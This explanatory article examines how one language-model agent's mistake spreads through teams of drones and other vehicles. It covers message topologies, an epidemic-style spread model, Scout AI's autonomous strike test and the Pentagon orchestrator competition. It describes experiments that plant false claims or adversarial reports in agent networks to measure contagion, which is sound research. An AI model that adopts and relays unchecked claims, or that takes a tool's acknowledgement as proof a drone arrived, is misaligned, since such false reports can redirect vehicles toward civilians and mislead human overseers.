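# Error cascades among language-model agents that coordinate teams of drones and other vehicles

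## What is an error cascade in a team of vehicles run by language models?

An error cascade occurs when one agent makes a mistake and other agents accept it as true and act on it. It can happen wherever several language models work on a shared task and read one another's output. In a team of drones or ground vehicles, the models' output also directs movement, so one false sentence can send several machines to the wrong place.

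Such teams are new, and most work on them uses simulators. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) surveys 22 earlier systems in which a language model directs drones. It counts 59 pairings of a system with a model family, only nine of which involved a real aircraft.

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text. It takes in text, and in many current models images too, and produces text. An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model an input, carries out whatever the model's output requests, and includes the result in the next input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this software scaffolding, and count tools, communication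 protocols and memory among its parts. The trained model itself is the *base model*. Several agents can share one base model and still do different jobs, because each has its own instructions and inputs.

An agent's *context* is the text available to it when it makes a decision: standing instructions, earlier messages, sensor reports and usually some record of its own recent actions. The agent has no other information except what the base model learned in training. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the loop in which an agent acts and observes. The agent cannot observe the true state of the world, so it keeps an estimate and updates it in each round. For teams, the paper adds a broadcasting step, in which the agent sends a message to its neighbours, and an error cascade cannot happen without this step.

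*Hallucination* usually means output that contradicts the facts or lacks support in the model's input. Lin and colleagues extend the term from text to agents' behaviour, and say it can arise at five places in an agent's loop: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation and communication. For example, an agent makes a perception error if it looks at a picture of one truck and reports a different one.

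### From text to movement

Several layers of ordinary software sit between the model's text and the propellers. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the simpler arrangements. The model receives a frame from the drone's forward camera, a fixed set of rules, an instruction such as "go to the black chair" and its previous five actions. It returns one of four actions (go, rotate, think or finished) as structured text. For "go", the model also gives a point in the image and a distance in metres. A rule-based controller converts these into a flight direction and moves the drone a short way, at most 3 metres per step in the simulated outdoor scenes, before the camera takes the next frame.

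Ramos Silva and Burke put the boundary higher up. Their agent issues *tool calls*, structured requests to run a named function such as "take off" or "go to location". A server checks each call and translates it into MAVLink, the messaging protocol that most open-source drones use. The autopilot, the firmware on the drone's flight controller, carries out the command and keeps the drone stable. The model works on a scale of seconds, while the onboard stabilising loops run hundreds of times per second and do not depend on the model.

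Designers also differ over how much planning they leave to the model. In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), the model plans the mission once and other software executes the plan, with limited replanning when an action fails. The agent in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) can call a conventional planning tool that uses a region's shape and the camera's field of view to calculate waypoints for covering the region.

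These lower layers catch some mistakes. Uysal and colleagues enforce altitude limits and a geofence, a boundary that the drone may not cross. Ramos Silva and Burke ran 110 simulated trials of geofence violations, and no aircraft left the permitted zone. But a command to follow the wrong truck, at a permitted height and inside the fence, breaks none of these rules, so the autopilot will carry it out.

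### Five agents and one civilian truck

Suppose a team has four drones and five agents, all running on the same base model. One agent, the *orchestrator*, splits the mission into tasks and assigns them. Each of the other four flies one drone, though its model need not run on board. (Of the 22 systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, only one ran its model on the flying aircraft.) The mission is to find a particular vehicle in a district of roads and yards. The drones' agents send the orchestrator text reports of what they see, and it replies in text.

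Park and colleagues have tested a similar team. In their study, a commander model writes one command per drone, and four sub-agents, all running on the same model, carry out the commands. They flew four drones in simulation and two in reality. Unlike the orchestrator in the imagined team, which receives only text, their commander receives every drone's camera frame. It could also run on a different model from the sub-agents, which the imagined orchestrator does not.

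Now Drone 2 passes over a civilian truck, and its agent reports it as the target.

An error cascade could plausibly start with a mistake in perception or arithmetic. In the real flights by Park and colleagues, the drones had to read three numbers from signs, and the commander had to add them up. Nine of the 18 flights failed, three of them because an agent misread a number or got the sum wrong. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier system, RoCo, in which robots' agents plan by talking to one another. The main limit on RoCo's real-world performance was wrong object detection by the vision software, so the agents began their conversation with wrong estimates of where things were.

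An error can spread through messages. The orchestrator receives the report "target located" with a position, but no picture to check it against. It sends Drones 1 and 3 to approach the position and keep the target in view, and Drone 4 to watch the road out. Drone 3 finds a truck at that position and reports the target in view, and Drone 1 does the same. Drone 4 never describes the truck, but it hovers over a junction, which would be pointless if the truck were not the target.

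*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output logically entails the claim, or if its conclusion or action would lose its basis were the claim removed from its context. Drones 1 and 3 meet the first condition and Drone 4 meets the second, so by this definition Drone 4's agent has made the mistake too. The second condition matters for vehicles in particular, because a search for the false sentence in the message log would miss an agent that acted on the claim only by flying somewhere.

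Xie and colleagues also define a running measure of the damage. Write s₁(t) to s₅(t) for the probability that each agent has adopted the claim by round t. The coverage of the error is their average:

S(t) = (s₁(t) + s₂(t) + s₃(t) + s₄(t) + s₅(t)) / 5

In any single run, coverage is the fraction of agents that rely on the claim. It is 0.2 when Drone 2 reports, 0.4 when the orchestrator retasks the team, and 1 when the other three comply. If coverage passes a chosen threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds, the team has reached *false consensus*. In this example, the team leaves the rest of the district unsearched and does to a civilian truck whatever the mission prescribes for the target.

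**Agents that share a base model can make the same mistake independently.** In a repeat of the mission where no drone receives another's report, directly or through the orchestrator, the four drones search sectors that overlap around the yard where the truck stands. Drone 2's agent mistakes the truck for the target. Drone 1's agent does the same ten minutes later, from another angle, and so do the other two, because their shared base model confuses this kind of truck with the vehicle in the description. The orchestrator receives four matching reports, and even if it were given a picture to check, it would use the same model.

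Coverage also ends at 1 in this run, so it cannot distinguish the two runs on its own. Safety engineers have long had separate names for the two kinds of failure. ISO's vocabulary standard *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines a *cascading failure* as the failure of one element that then causes another element to fail. In a *common-cause failure*, two or more elements fail as a direct result of a single event or root cause, and a note in the standard says these are not cascading failures. In the second run, the root cause is the base model's weakness with this truck.

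The standard uses a further term, common mode failure, when the elements also fail in the same manner. In one of its examples, two temperature sensors check each other, and the system goes into a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both drift the same way, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system keeps running. A cross-check among four agents fails for the same reason if they all misread a truck in the same way.

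Reid and colleagues, writing about office software, make the same distinction between what they call cascading reliability failures and monoculture collapse. They illustrate each with an invented case. In the first, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units on a chart as 105 thousand, and the purchasing, production and shipping agents all plan for the larger number. In the second, five fraud-detection agents that share a base model all miss the same new scheme, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

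The distinction determines which remedies can work. A filter that holds back Drone 2's report until someone has verified it stops the first run at a coverage of 0.2. The filter doesn't change what the drones see in the second run, where each agent made the mistake from its own camera. Running the four drones on different base models might help in the second run. How much it helps depends on whether different models err on different cases, which researchers have measured. Using different models is a much weaker defence in the first run, where an agent only has to accept a plausible instruction from its orchestrator for the error to spread.

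An investigator could tell the two cases apart by replaying each drone's camera frames to its agent without the other agents' messages. If Drone 3's agent then reports an ordinary truck, it had adopted the others' claim. If it still reports the target, it didn't need the messages to make the mistake. Real incidents may well be mixed, for example with two agents misreading the truck on their own and two more adopting their claim.

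### Errors that stay inside one agent

Both runs involve several agents going wrong. A single agent can also go steadily further wrong on a long task, even without teammates or a shared model. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) calls one form of this problem "history error accumulation", in which an early mistake stays in the agent's working state, later steps reuse it as if it were correct, and the results are consistent but wrong. For example, Drone 2's agent might have six entries in its context recording that it is tracking the target, and add a seventh even after it gets a clearer view of the truck.

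*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines a related pattern, in which agents repeat their earlier mistakes until the task breaks down. A manual review of annotated agent failures on three text-based benchmarks found the pattern in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). According to the paper, judging which steps were correct on such tasks is subjective, so these are rough estimates.

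Ramos Silva and Burke simulated a 37.8-minute drone survey, which succeeded when a fixed script controlled it. When a language model supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed. They attribute the wider difficulty with multi-step missions to where the information was kept. The mission's starting point, its legs and the test for completion existed only in the model's context, while the tools' reports referred to the whole mission but were based only on the current leg. The models acted on those reports. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore consider the tools partly at fault. An agent can apparently take a false premise from its own equipment as readily as from another agent.

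Errors in one agent's context become a cascade only when that agent sends out its conclusion and another agent adopts it.

### Who reads whom

How far a mistake can spread through messages depends on the *topology*, the pattern of who sends messages to whom. Xie and colleagues draw a link from one agent to another when the first agent's output enters the second agent's context. Two drones in radio contact therefore have no link unless software adds the output of one to the context of the other.

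In a *chain*, each agent passes its output to the next. The orchestrator writes to Drone 1's agent, which writes to Drone 2's, and so on to Drone 4's, over four one-way links. Drone 2's false report reaches Drone 3 and then Drone 4. The orchestrator and Drone 1 come earlier in the chain, so they don't read it unless the last agent reports back.

In a *star*, every message goes through a hub. The five-agent team is a star, with the orchestrator at the centre and a two-way link to each drone (eight one-way links). Drone 2's report can reach the other drones only if the orchestrator passes it on or acts on it, so the orchestrator is a good place to check for errors. But a mistake by the orchestrator goes straight to all four drones. Li and colleagues list this single point of failure among the known weaknesses of centralised robot teams.

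In a *mesh*, every agent sends messages to every other agent, so a team of five has twenty one-way links. Drone 2's report enters the contexts of the other four agents at once, as would a correction if any agent produced one. Even without these links, four agents that run on the same base model can each misreport the same civilian truck.

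## How do the agents assign tasks and share plans?

Topology determines which agents read a message, but not which agents must obey it. In the imagined team, Drone 2's report moved three aircraft because the orchestrator turned it into orders. In a real system, how far a mistake can spread also depends on which agents can reassign others and what each agent can check before acting.

In a hierarchical design, an orchestrator assigns tasks to agents on the vehicles. In a peer-to-peer design, the drones divide the tasks among themselves, and no agent commands the others. In a single-agent design, one language model commands every drone, and the drones have none of their own.

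### Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator

In February 2026 the press reported on a closed military test in central California. Scout AI, a US start-up, had used a hierarchical system called Fury Orchestrator to find a target and destroy it with an explosive drone. One of the company's sample orders is to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield and send confirmation.

TechSpot describes a model with more than 100 billion parameters that plans the mission and delegates parts of it to models with around 10 billion parameters, which run on the ground vehicle and the drones. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) Each vehicle's own controllers form a third layer. According to Scout AI, the orchestrator reads the documentation and tool definitions for each vehicle, then writes instructions suited to that vehicle's software in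 JSON, a structured text format. The company leaves the flight controllers unchanged.

The higher layers direct the lower ones. NextGen Defense, a trade outlet, reports that Fury, the orchestrator, verifies the mission plan, assigns each vehicle a role, monitors progress and adjusts tasks as needed. Fury can therefore retask any vehicle. It is unclear from the published accounts whether one vehicle's agent can retask another.

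If the large model misreads the order and measures the 500 metres from the wrong airfield, every agent below it receives the wrong location as part of its task. An agent could notice the mistake only if its context also included the commander's original words. An error in the documentation for one type of drone would affect every drone of that type.

A drone's agent could also pass a false claim up to the orchestrator by reporting the wrong truck as the target. Fury's orchestrator may be better able to notice this than the text-only one in the imagined team. Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors, says that Fury monitors live video as well as telemetry, the measurements each vehicle sends back. But New Atlas reports that Fury relies mainly on simple cameras rather than radar or lidar, so checking the target again would probably use the same kind of evidence as the first report.

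Sacra says that the orchestrator assigns subtasks in natural language, so a message can include a claim along with the task. An agent told to "follow the target" is also told that the truck is the target, whereas a controller given a JSON instruction to fly to a position is told only where to go. Flaherty says in *Swarm control* that Fury uses a vision-language-action model, which takes in video and a text instruction and directly outputs commands for a robot. If the models on the vehicles work this way, an agent could act on a misidentified truck without writing down what it took the truck to be.

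According to Sacra, Fury presents its plan for human approval and then assigns the subtasks. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, says that Fury "keeps the human at the center", a phrase that doesn't specify what the human decides. Flaherty reports that Fury ran on real hardware without scripted control or manual intervention, and TechSpot says that it located and destroyed its target autonomously.

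These accounts are compatible, since a commander could approve a plan and then let the system run. But according to Sacra, Fury also updates the plan as conditions change. If updates don't go back to the commander, a later false sighting could redirect the vehicles without anyone approving the change.

Scout AI has not disclosed which models it used, or whether the large and small ones belong to the same family, meaning models that one developer trained in similar ways. If they do, common-cause failure is a risk even when the orchestrator checks the video. It is also unclear what the commander saw before the strike, and whether the demonstration included the approval step that Sacra describes. One successful strike is not enough to estimate how often the system fails.

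*Low-Altitude Agentic Networks* (2026), a research design, divides the work in much the same way. Large models on the ground or at a nearby edge server interpret the mission and repair unusual problems in the workflow. A small model on each drone handles routine decisions, and conventional controllers fly the aircraft. The drones send back results as "evidence" that updates the state of the workflow, so a mistaken sighting could enter the record that the large model uses to plan. On drones with little computing power, the design replaces the small model with a simple deterministic program. Those drones would then have no language model to pick up the ground model's mistakes, but the ground model could still send them to the wrong place.

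### The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wants software of this kind from several suppliers. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a competition with up to $100 million in awards. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, runs the competition with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

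The competition asks for a software layer that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by a fleet of vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then the director of DAWG, said commanders should be able to state in plain language the effects, constraints, timing and priorities they want. He also said the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

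The work proceeds in sprints of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one cannot enter the next. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection. The aim is to remove the current need for at least one trained operator per drone for all but the most basic tasks.

On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon said it had advanced its programme for software that lets one operator direct a mixed drone fleet (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). Its statement places the operator "at the center of autonomous operations" but doesn't specify which decisions the operator must make personally. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested the entries live, and the Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

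The launch announcement calls for plain-language commands but does not mention language models, though at least some entrants appear to use them. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that SpaceX and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, are working together on the whole project. OpenAI takes part through a partner, Applied Intuition, and limits its contribution to functions such as voice control. OpenAI's technology will not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or select targets.

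Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, not control how drones behave. A system that kept to this limit could still mistranslate an order and send the whole fleet to the wrong yard. But errors could not cascade between agents, because a single language model would translate the commands and no language-model agents would exchange messages. No public evidence shows whether any entrant puts language-model agents on the vehicles, as Scout AI did. Scout AI also calls its product, Fury, an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", but the shared name doesn't show that Fury is an entry in the competition.

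NextGen Defense reports that the entrants' software must fuse data from across the fleet in real time. A false sighting by one vehicle could therefore enter the shared data that every other vehicle relies on, even if no vehicle reads another's text.

Other orchestration contracts are harder to classify. NODA AI (2026) announced a $100 million award from the department in August for software that "interprets commander's intent" and directs mixed fleets. The announcement doesn't mention the competition or a language model, so the award can't count as an example of either.

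### Drones that bid for tasks

Drones can also divide up a mission without an orchestrator, and engineers have built systems that do so without any language model. Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, simulated eight small drones that search a grid of sectors and bid for the ones that become free. Drone i bids for sector j according to its distance from the sector's centre:

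bid = C × (1 + distance / δ)

The authors set the base cost C to 2 and the scaling factor δ to 10. With distances in metres, a drone 5 metres away bids 3 and one 10 metres away bids 4. The lowest bid wins if the drone's remaining budget covers it. When a drone's battery fails, its sectors return to the market and usually go to a neighbour.

The team uses a different rule for sightings. A drone that detects a target stops searching and recruits its three nearest neighbours, which fly to positions 120 degrees apart around the spot. Each of these verifiers votes yes or no based on its own sensor. The team confirms the target if every working verifier votes yes. If any votes no, the team discards the sighting and the verifiers return to the market.

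In this system, a drone can retask its peers only to have them check its claim. If Drone 2 mistook the civilian truck for the target, the other drones would fly to the truck, as they did in the first imagined run, but each would then inspect it independently. This check is weak if the verifiers share a flaw in perception, because they will all vote yes. It is also weak if verifiers break down, because they drop out of the count and a single survivor can confirm the target.

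Giacomossi and colleagues' system reassigns tasks in flight without a language model, so this ability alone does not show that a system uses one. Commercial autonomy software such as Shield AI's Hivemind therefore belongs in this comparison only if a language model helps reassign the tasks.

Language-model agents can bid as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to adapt the Contract Net Protocol, an established method for dividing work among software agents:

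1. A manager agent announces a task and its requirements to all candidates.
2. Each candidate replies with a bid that gives its estimated completion time, its confidence and the resources it needs.
3. The manager awards the task to the best bidder.
4. The winner does the work and reports the result.

Here, whichever agent acts as manager for a task can assign it by awarding it to a bidder. Bids can contain false claims in more ways than in the simulated auction, where software calculates each bid using a distance. A language model might overstate its confidence or misjudge how long the task will take. The task announcement is a larger risk because every candidate reads it, including those that lose the auction. If it asks for a drone to "keep the target truck in view", they all read that the truck is the target.

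*LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to assign tasks to drones, recommends that the auction or consensus protocol make the final decision about which drone owns a task, because agreement, conflicts and deadlines need explicit rules. A drone's language model can support this process by explaining the drone's bid in terms of its energy, distance, risk and sensor capability, requesting missing information from neighbours, and analysing why an earlier claim to a task failed.

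The auction prevents two drones from claiming the same task, but it can still assign a task based on a false premise. If a civilian truck is misidentified as a target, for example, the auction will assign the most suitable drone to follow it.

### Drones that pass on notes

Bidding determines who does a task, but drones that work as peers also need to share what they have found. Han and colleagues describe drones that exchange short messages, for example that a road is blocked or a target is uncertain, instead of full video. This saves bandwidth, but the receiver again has no picture to check.

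*Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (Iannoli, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without auctions or an orchestrator, tested with ten simulated drones in a search-and-rescue mission. Each drone has its own small language model, and its agent chooses actions only for that drone. Agents share information as notes, each containing one piece of knowledge, the time of the observation, a category and the name of the drone that first produced it.

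Before each decision, software assembles the agent's context from a fixed part containing the mission and operating policy, a queue of notes from the drone's own tools, and queues of notes from each neighbour. When a queue is full, the software deletes the oldest notes.

Notes are not orders, so no drone can directly retask another. A neighbour's false note also can't rewrite the mission, because the fixed part of the context never changes. But the note can still influence an agent's next action, because it is part of the context the agent uses to choose that action. Suppose Drone 2's detection tool returns "target located" for the civilian truck. The neighbours receive this result as a note, and each may decide on its own to fly to the truck. The outcome would be much like the one under the orchestrator.

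Separate software, the *gossip engine*, selects which notes to pass on. For each neighbour, it compares a candidate note with notes of the same category in that neighbour's queue. If the queue already holds a similar, recent note, the neighbour probably has the information, so the engine suppresses the new note. If the information looks new, the engine sends the note in full or requests a shorter version from the language model.

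The engine tests whether a note is new to the receiver, not whether it is true, so a false sighting counts as new to every drone that hasn't heard it. A correction such as "The truck at the yard is not the target" resembles the note it corrects, and a measure of similarity in meaning might treat it as a repeat. Iannoli and colleagues don't report that this happened, but the rule seems to allow it. The model might also change "possible target" to "target" when it shortens a note. The originator's name lets receivers recognise that several copies of a claim all came from Drone 2.

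### One model for every drone

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, by several of the same researchers, removes messages between agents by having one model command ten simulated drones through tool calls. A user describes the mission in ordinary language, and then no human is involved until it ends. Telemetry, sensor readings and tool results go back into the model's context before its next decision.

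Only the model can command the drones, which it does through tool calls. It can retask any drone at any time, and no drone can retask another or refuse a valid command because the target looks wrong. Software rejects malformed commands, such as a take-off without a positive altitude. It also checks for certain errors, such as the model inferring that a task is complete without checking the drones' state, or trying to finish while a drone is still in the air. When it finds one, it adds a short instruction to the context telling the model to check again.

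With only one agent, errors cannot cascade between agents, but every drone's movements depend on that agent's context. If the model records the civilian truck as the target, that record can influence every later command to all ten aircraft. The researchers also gave some of the models they tested a tool that sends several drones to new positions in one call, so a single wrong call could redirect much of the swarm.

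False claims can come from the model's own reasoning, a faulty sensor or a misreading of what a tool returned. For example, when the model tells a drone to fly somewhere, the software may only confirm that it received the command, so the model has to check the drone's position later to find out whether it arrived. A model that treats the confirmation as proof of arrival will plan the next step as if the drone were already there, even if it isn't.

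### Designs that change during a mission

Han and colleagues expect practical systems to mix these designs. A central dispatcher might assign tasks to the fleet at the start, and nearby drones might then coordinate with each other to respond to local events. Han and colleagues also suggest that a system could choose its mode based on the mission's scale, connectivity, uncertainty and safety requirements.

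An agent's ability to retask others could then change during the flight. Scout AI says Fury can work with degraded communications, and NODA AI says its missions continue when communications degrade. If the orchestrator tells the drones to follow the wrong truck and then loses contact with them, they may keep following it after the orchestrator discovers the mistake.

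## How does one agent's mistake spread through messages?

Each of the other agents in the imagined team could have ignored the message it received, checked it, or adopted Drone 2's claim by asserting it or acting on it. An agent that adopted the claim could also have dropped it later. A model of the spread therefore needs the probability that an agent adopts a claim, the probability that it later drops the claim, and a record of whose messages each agent reads. Xie and colleagues adapted such a model from the mathematics of epidemics and compared it with the behaviour of real language-model agents.

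### The rule for one round

The model follows one false claim, such as "the truck at the yard is the target". In each round, agents read the messages sent to them and write their own. As before, sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t. The rule has three other ingredients:

- β, the *transmission probability*, is the chance that a message from an agent holding the claim leads one reader to adopt it.
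- δ, the *recovery rate*, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round. It combines forgetting, self-correction and outside checks in one number.
- A, the message graph, is a grid of ones and zeros. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, and 0 if it doesn't.

If Drone 1's agent reads only the orchestrator, and the orchestrator holds the claim with probability s, Drone 1 adopts it from that message with probability βs. An agent that reads several others avoids the claim only if every one of their messages fails to pass it on. The model multiplies those chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1:

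fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))

An agent holds the claim in the next round if it already held it and didn't recover, or if it didn't hold it and has now adopted it:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) fᵢ(t)

The multiplication assumes that each message succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful when several messages repeat one sighting. The rule also gives averages over many runs, so a predicted coverage of 50% could mean that half the team is wrong in every run or that the whole team is wrong in half of the runs.

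### When a small error grows

Xie and colleagues derive a shortcut for the early stage, when every sᵢ is still small. Products of small numbers are then negligible, so fᵢ is roughly β times the sum of the probabilities of the agents that agent i reads. Almost every agent is still free of the claim, so the factor (1 − sᵢ) is close to 1. The rule for the whole team becomes

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

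where s is the list of all the agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged.

How fast this list grows depends on the *spectral radius* of A, written ρ(A), which measures how strongly the pattern of links multiplies whatever passes through it per round over the long run. For a small team, you can find it by giving every agent the number 1, repeatedly replacing each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, and measuring the long-run growth per round.

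In a full mesh of five, each agent reads four others, so every number grows from 1 to 4, then 16, then 64. The spectral radius is 4. In a two-way star, the hub reads four drones and gets 4, while each drone reads only the hub and stays at 1. After another step, all five agents have 4. The numbers grow fourfold every two steps, an average of twofold per step, so the spectral radius is 2.

Each round therefore multiplies a small error by about (1 − δ) + βρ(A) in the long run. The error grows if this exceeds 1, which is the same as

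βρ(A) > δ

Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. In the star, βρ(A) is 0.2, which is less than 0.3, so the error dies out. In the mesh it is 0.4, so the error grows.

Under the full rule, an error can meet the growth condition and still fall far short of false consensus. If only the orchestrator starts with the claim, coverage in the star begins at 20%, rises to 22% after one round, then falls to 21%, 18% and 16%. In the mesh, coverage rises from 20% to about 23% and settles near 22%, an average of about one wrong agent in five, because recovery balances new adoptions. With the same recovery rate, β would have to be about 0.17 for coverage in the mesh to settle at half the team.

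The outcome is very different if β is 0.67 and δ is 0. In the star, a false claim that starts at the hub reaches each drone with probability 0.67 in the first round, so coverage is (1 + 4 × 0.67) / 5, or about 74%. The claim reaches each remaining drone with the same probability in the second round, which raises coverage to about 91%.

### What the fitted numbers measure

The values 0.67 and 0 come from an experiment in which Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each topology. They planted a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected once its output contained the exact codeword. They searched for the β and δ that best reproduced the average coverage over time.

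| Topology | Spectral radius | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves are typically off by about 3 percentage points for the star and the one-way chain, 4 for the mesh and 7 for the chain with return links. Each fit adjusts two parameters to match only four points, so this close match is weak evidence for the model.

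A codeword also differs from a false claim because an agent has no reason to reject a meaningless codeword. A recovery rate near zero is therefore weak evidence about whether agents would notice that a truck is the wrong one. And an agent can repeat a codeword without relying on it.

The fits also do not test whether an error's starting point affects how it spreads. The researchers gave every agent in the model the same initial probability, equal to the average coverage they had observed after the first round, so the model has no error that starts at a hub to compare with one that starts at a worker.

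The researchers also estimated the transmission probability, β, for two ready-made agent frameworks, LangGraph and AutoGen, first without and then with their own protective message layer. Without the layer, LangGraph's star had a β of 0.42 and final coverage of 80%, while AutoGen's mesh had a β of 0.26 and final coverage of 76%. β evidently varies with the software and the task, so a designer could not assume a value of 0.67 for a drone team.

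### A chain has no loops

The growth condition wrongly predicts that an error cannot spread through a one-way chain. The first agent reads nobody, so its number becomes 0 in the first step of the adding procedure. The second agent's number becomes 0 a step later, and after five steps every number is 0. The spectral radius ρ(A) is therefore 0, so the condition βρ(A) > δ cannot hold, however persuasive the messages are. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain that Xie and colleagues tested.

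The full rule works in this case. With β at 0.92 and no recovery, a claim that starts with the first agent crosses all four links in four rounds with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%. The shortcut fails because the spectral radius describes growth that could continue indefinitely, which requires loops that can return a claim to agents that already passed it on. A chain has no loops, but a claim can still reach all five agents in four successful handoffs.

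The paper attributes the cascades to a growth rate above the threshold, but that explanation also cannot apply to two of the frameworks in its main experiments. LangChain and MetaGPT both ran as one-way sequences of roles such as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer. Later agents read the accumulated work of earlier ones, not just the latest message, which adds forward links but no loops. Both frameworks therefore still have a spectral radius of 0, yet a planted error reached 89% and 100% of their agents.

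In a relay of drones, the chance that a mistake reaches the last drone can be estimated by multiplying the probabilities that each remaining link passes it on. Where the mistake starts limits how many agents it can affect. In a chain that runs from the orchestrator through Drones 1 to 4, a mistake by Drone 2 can affect at most Drones 2, 3 and 4, which are 60% of the agents.

### More links, or weaker ones

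The mesh has twice the spectral radius of the star, but its fitted β is little more than half as large. Multiplying the two gives 1.34 for the star and 1.48 for the mesh, so the extra links barely changed the early growth rate. One possible reason is that an agent reading four messages at once gives each less weight. Two fits can't establish this, but whether agents discount messages in this way matters for any claim that dense networks are more dangerous.

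Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work out both possibilities. Their model also separates events that δ lumps together. An agent that receives a claim may reject it before passing it on, or adopt it and correct itself later, and it may afterwards lose the correction. In the simplest version, an error grows early on if

q × τ × ρ(A) > 1

where q is the chance that an agent exposed to the claim adopts it, and τ is the total exposure that one link delivers while the sender holds the claim.

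If every link keeps its full strength, adding links raises ρ(A) and the error spreads more easily. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, the growth factor is the same for every topology in which every agent has at least one reader. The five-agent star and mesh would then have the same early threshold, though the error could still take different routes and reach different numbers of agents.

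Most agent software copies the full message into each reader's context, which resembles the version with constant strength per link. A radio channel with limited capacity might be closer to the other version if messages must get shorter as recipients are added.

Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and the planted false report had a stated reliability of 0.80. On average, 0.67 direct neighbours adopted the false answer when the first agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five, which is one-third of the exposed neighbours each time.

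That share follows from the design, because two of the six private sources were less reliable than the false report, and the model followed the source with the higher reliability score in all 420 decisions. The experiment confirms that a well-connected agent exposes more teammates to its mistake, but it does not show how often an agent would accept a wrong report that carries no reliability score. In the 12 questions that the researchers ran to completion, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents in the sparsest network and 33% in both denser ones, so the links added between the middle network and the densest one did not spread it further.

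The threshold of 1 is also less sharp in a small team than the formula suggests. In simulations of 32 agents, Niu and colleagues counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents adopted the claim. In one series, outbreaks occurred in about 5% of runs when the growth factor was 0.64 and in about 20% when it was 1.2, so most errors faded even above the threshold.

In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents, running on three different base models, answer factual questions for five rounds while an adversary introduced false claims. When the agents were connected in a ring, so that each had few neighbours, each existing error caused an estimated 0.86 new ones. In Jamshidi's model, errors should fade when this number is below 1, but the error rate rose by 18% between the first and last rounds. The model also allows agents to make new errors each round, as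 well as copy old ones, which may explain the discrepancy.

Errors rose by 37% in the full mesh and by 45% in the hub network, where a few agents had most of the links. The average cascade reached 2.1 agents in the ring, 4.8 in the mesh and 5.6 in the hub network. The hub network has fewer links than the full mesh, so the number of links alone does not determine how far a mistake spreads.

### Six frameworks and one outdated notice

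In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues put a false claim in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then ran the task in six frameworks, with four agents in each chain or star and three in each mesh.

| Framework | Topology | Average final coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
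| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% |

The claim moved through the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, coverage jumped once the hub adopted the claim, and LangGraph reached high coverage by the second step. The claim spread through the meshes almost at once because all their agents read the same conversation.

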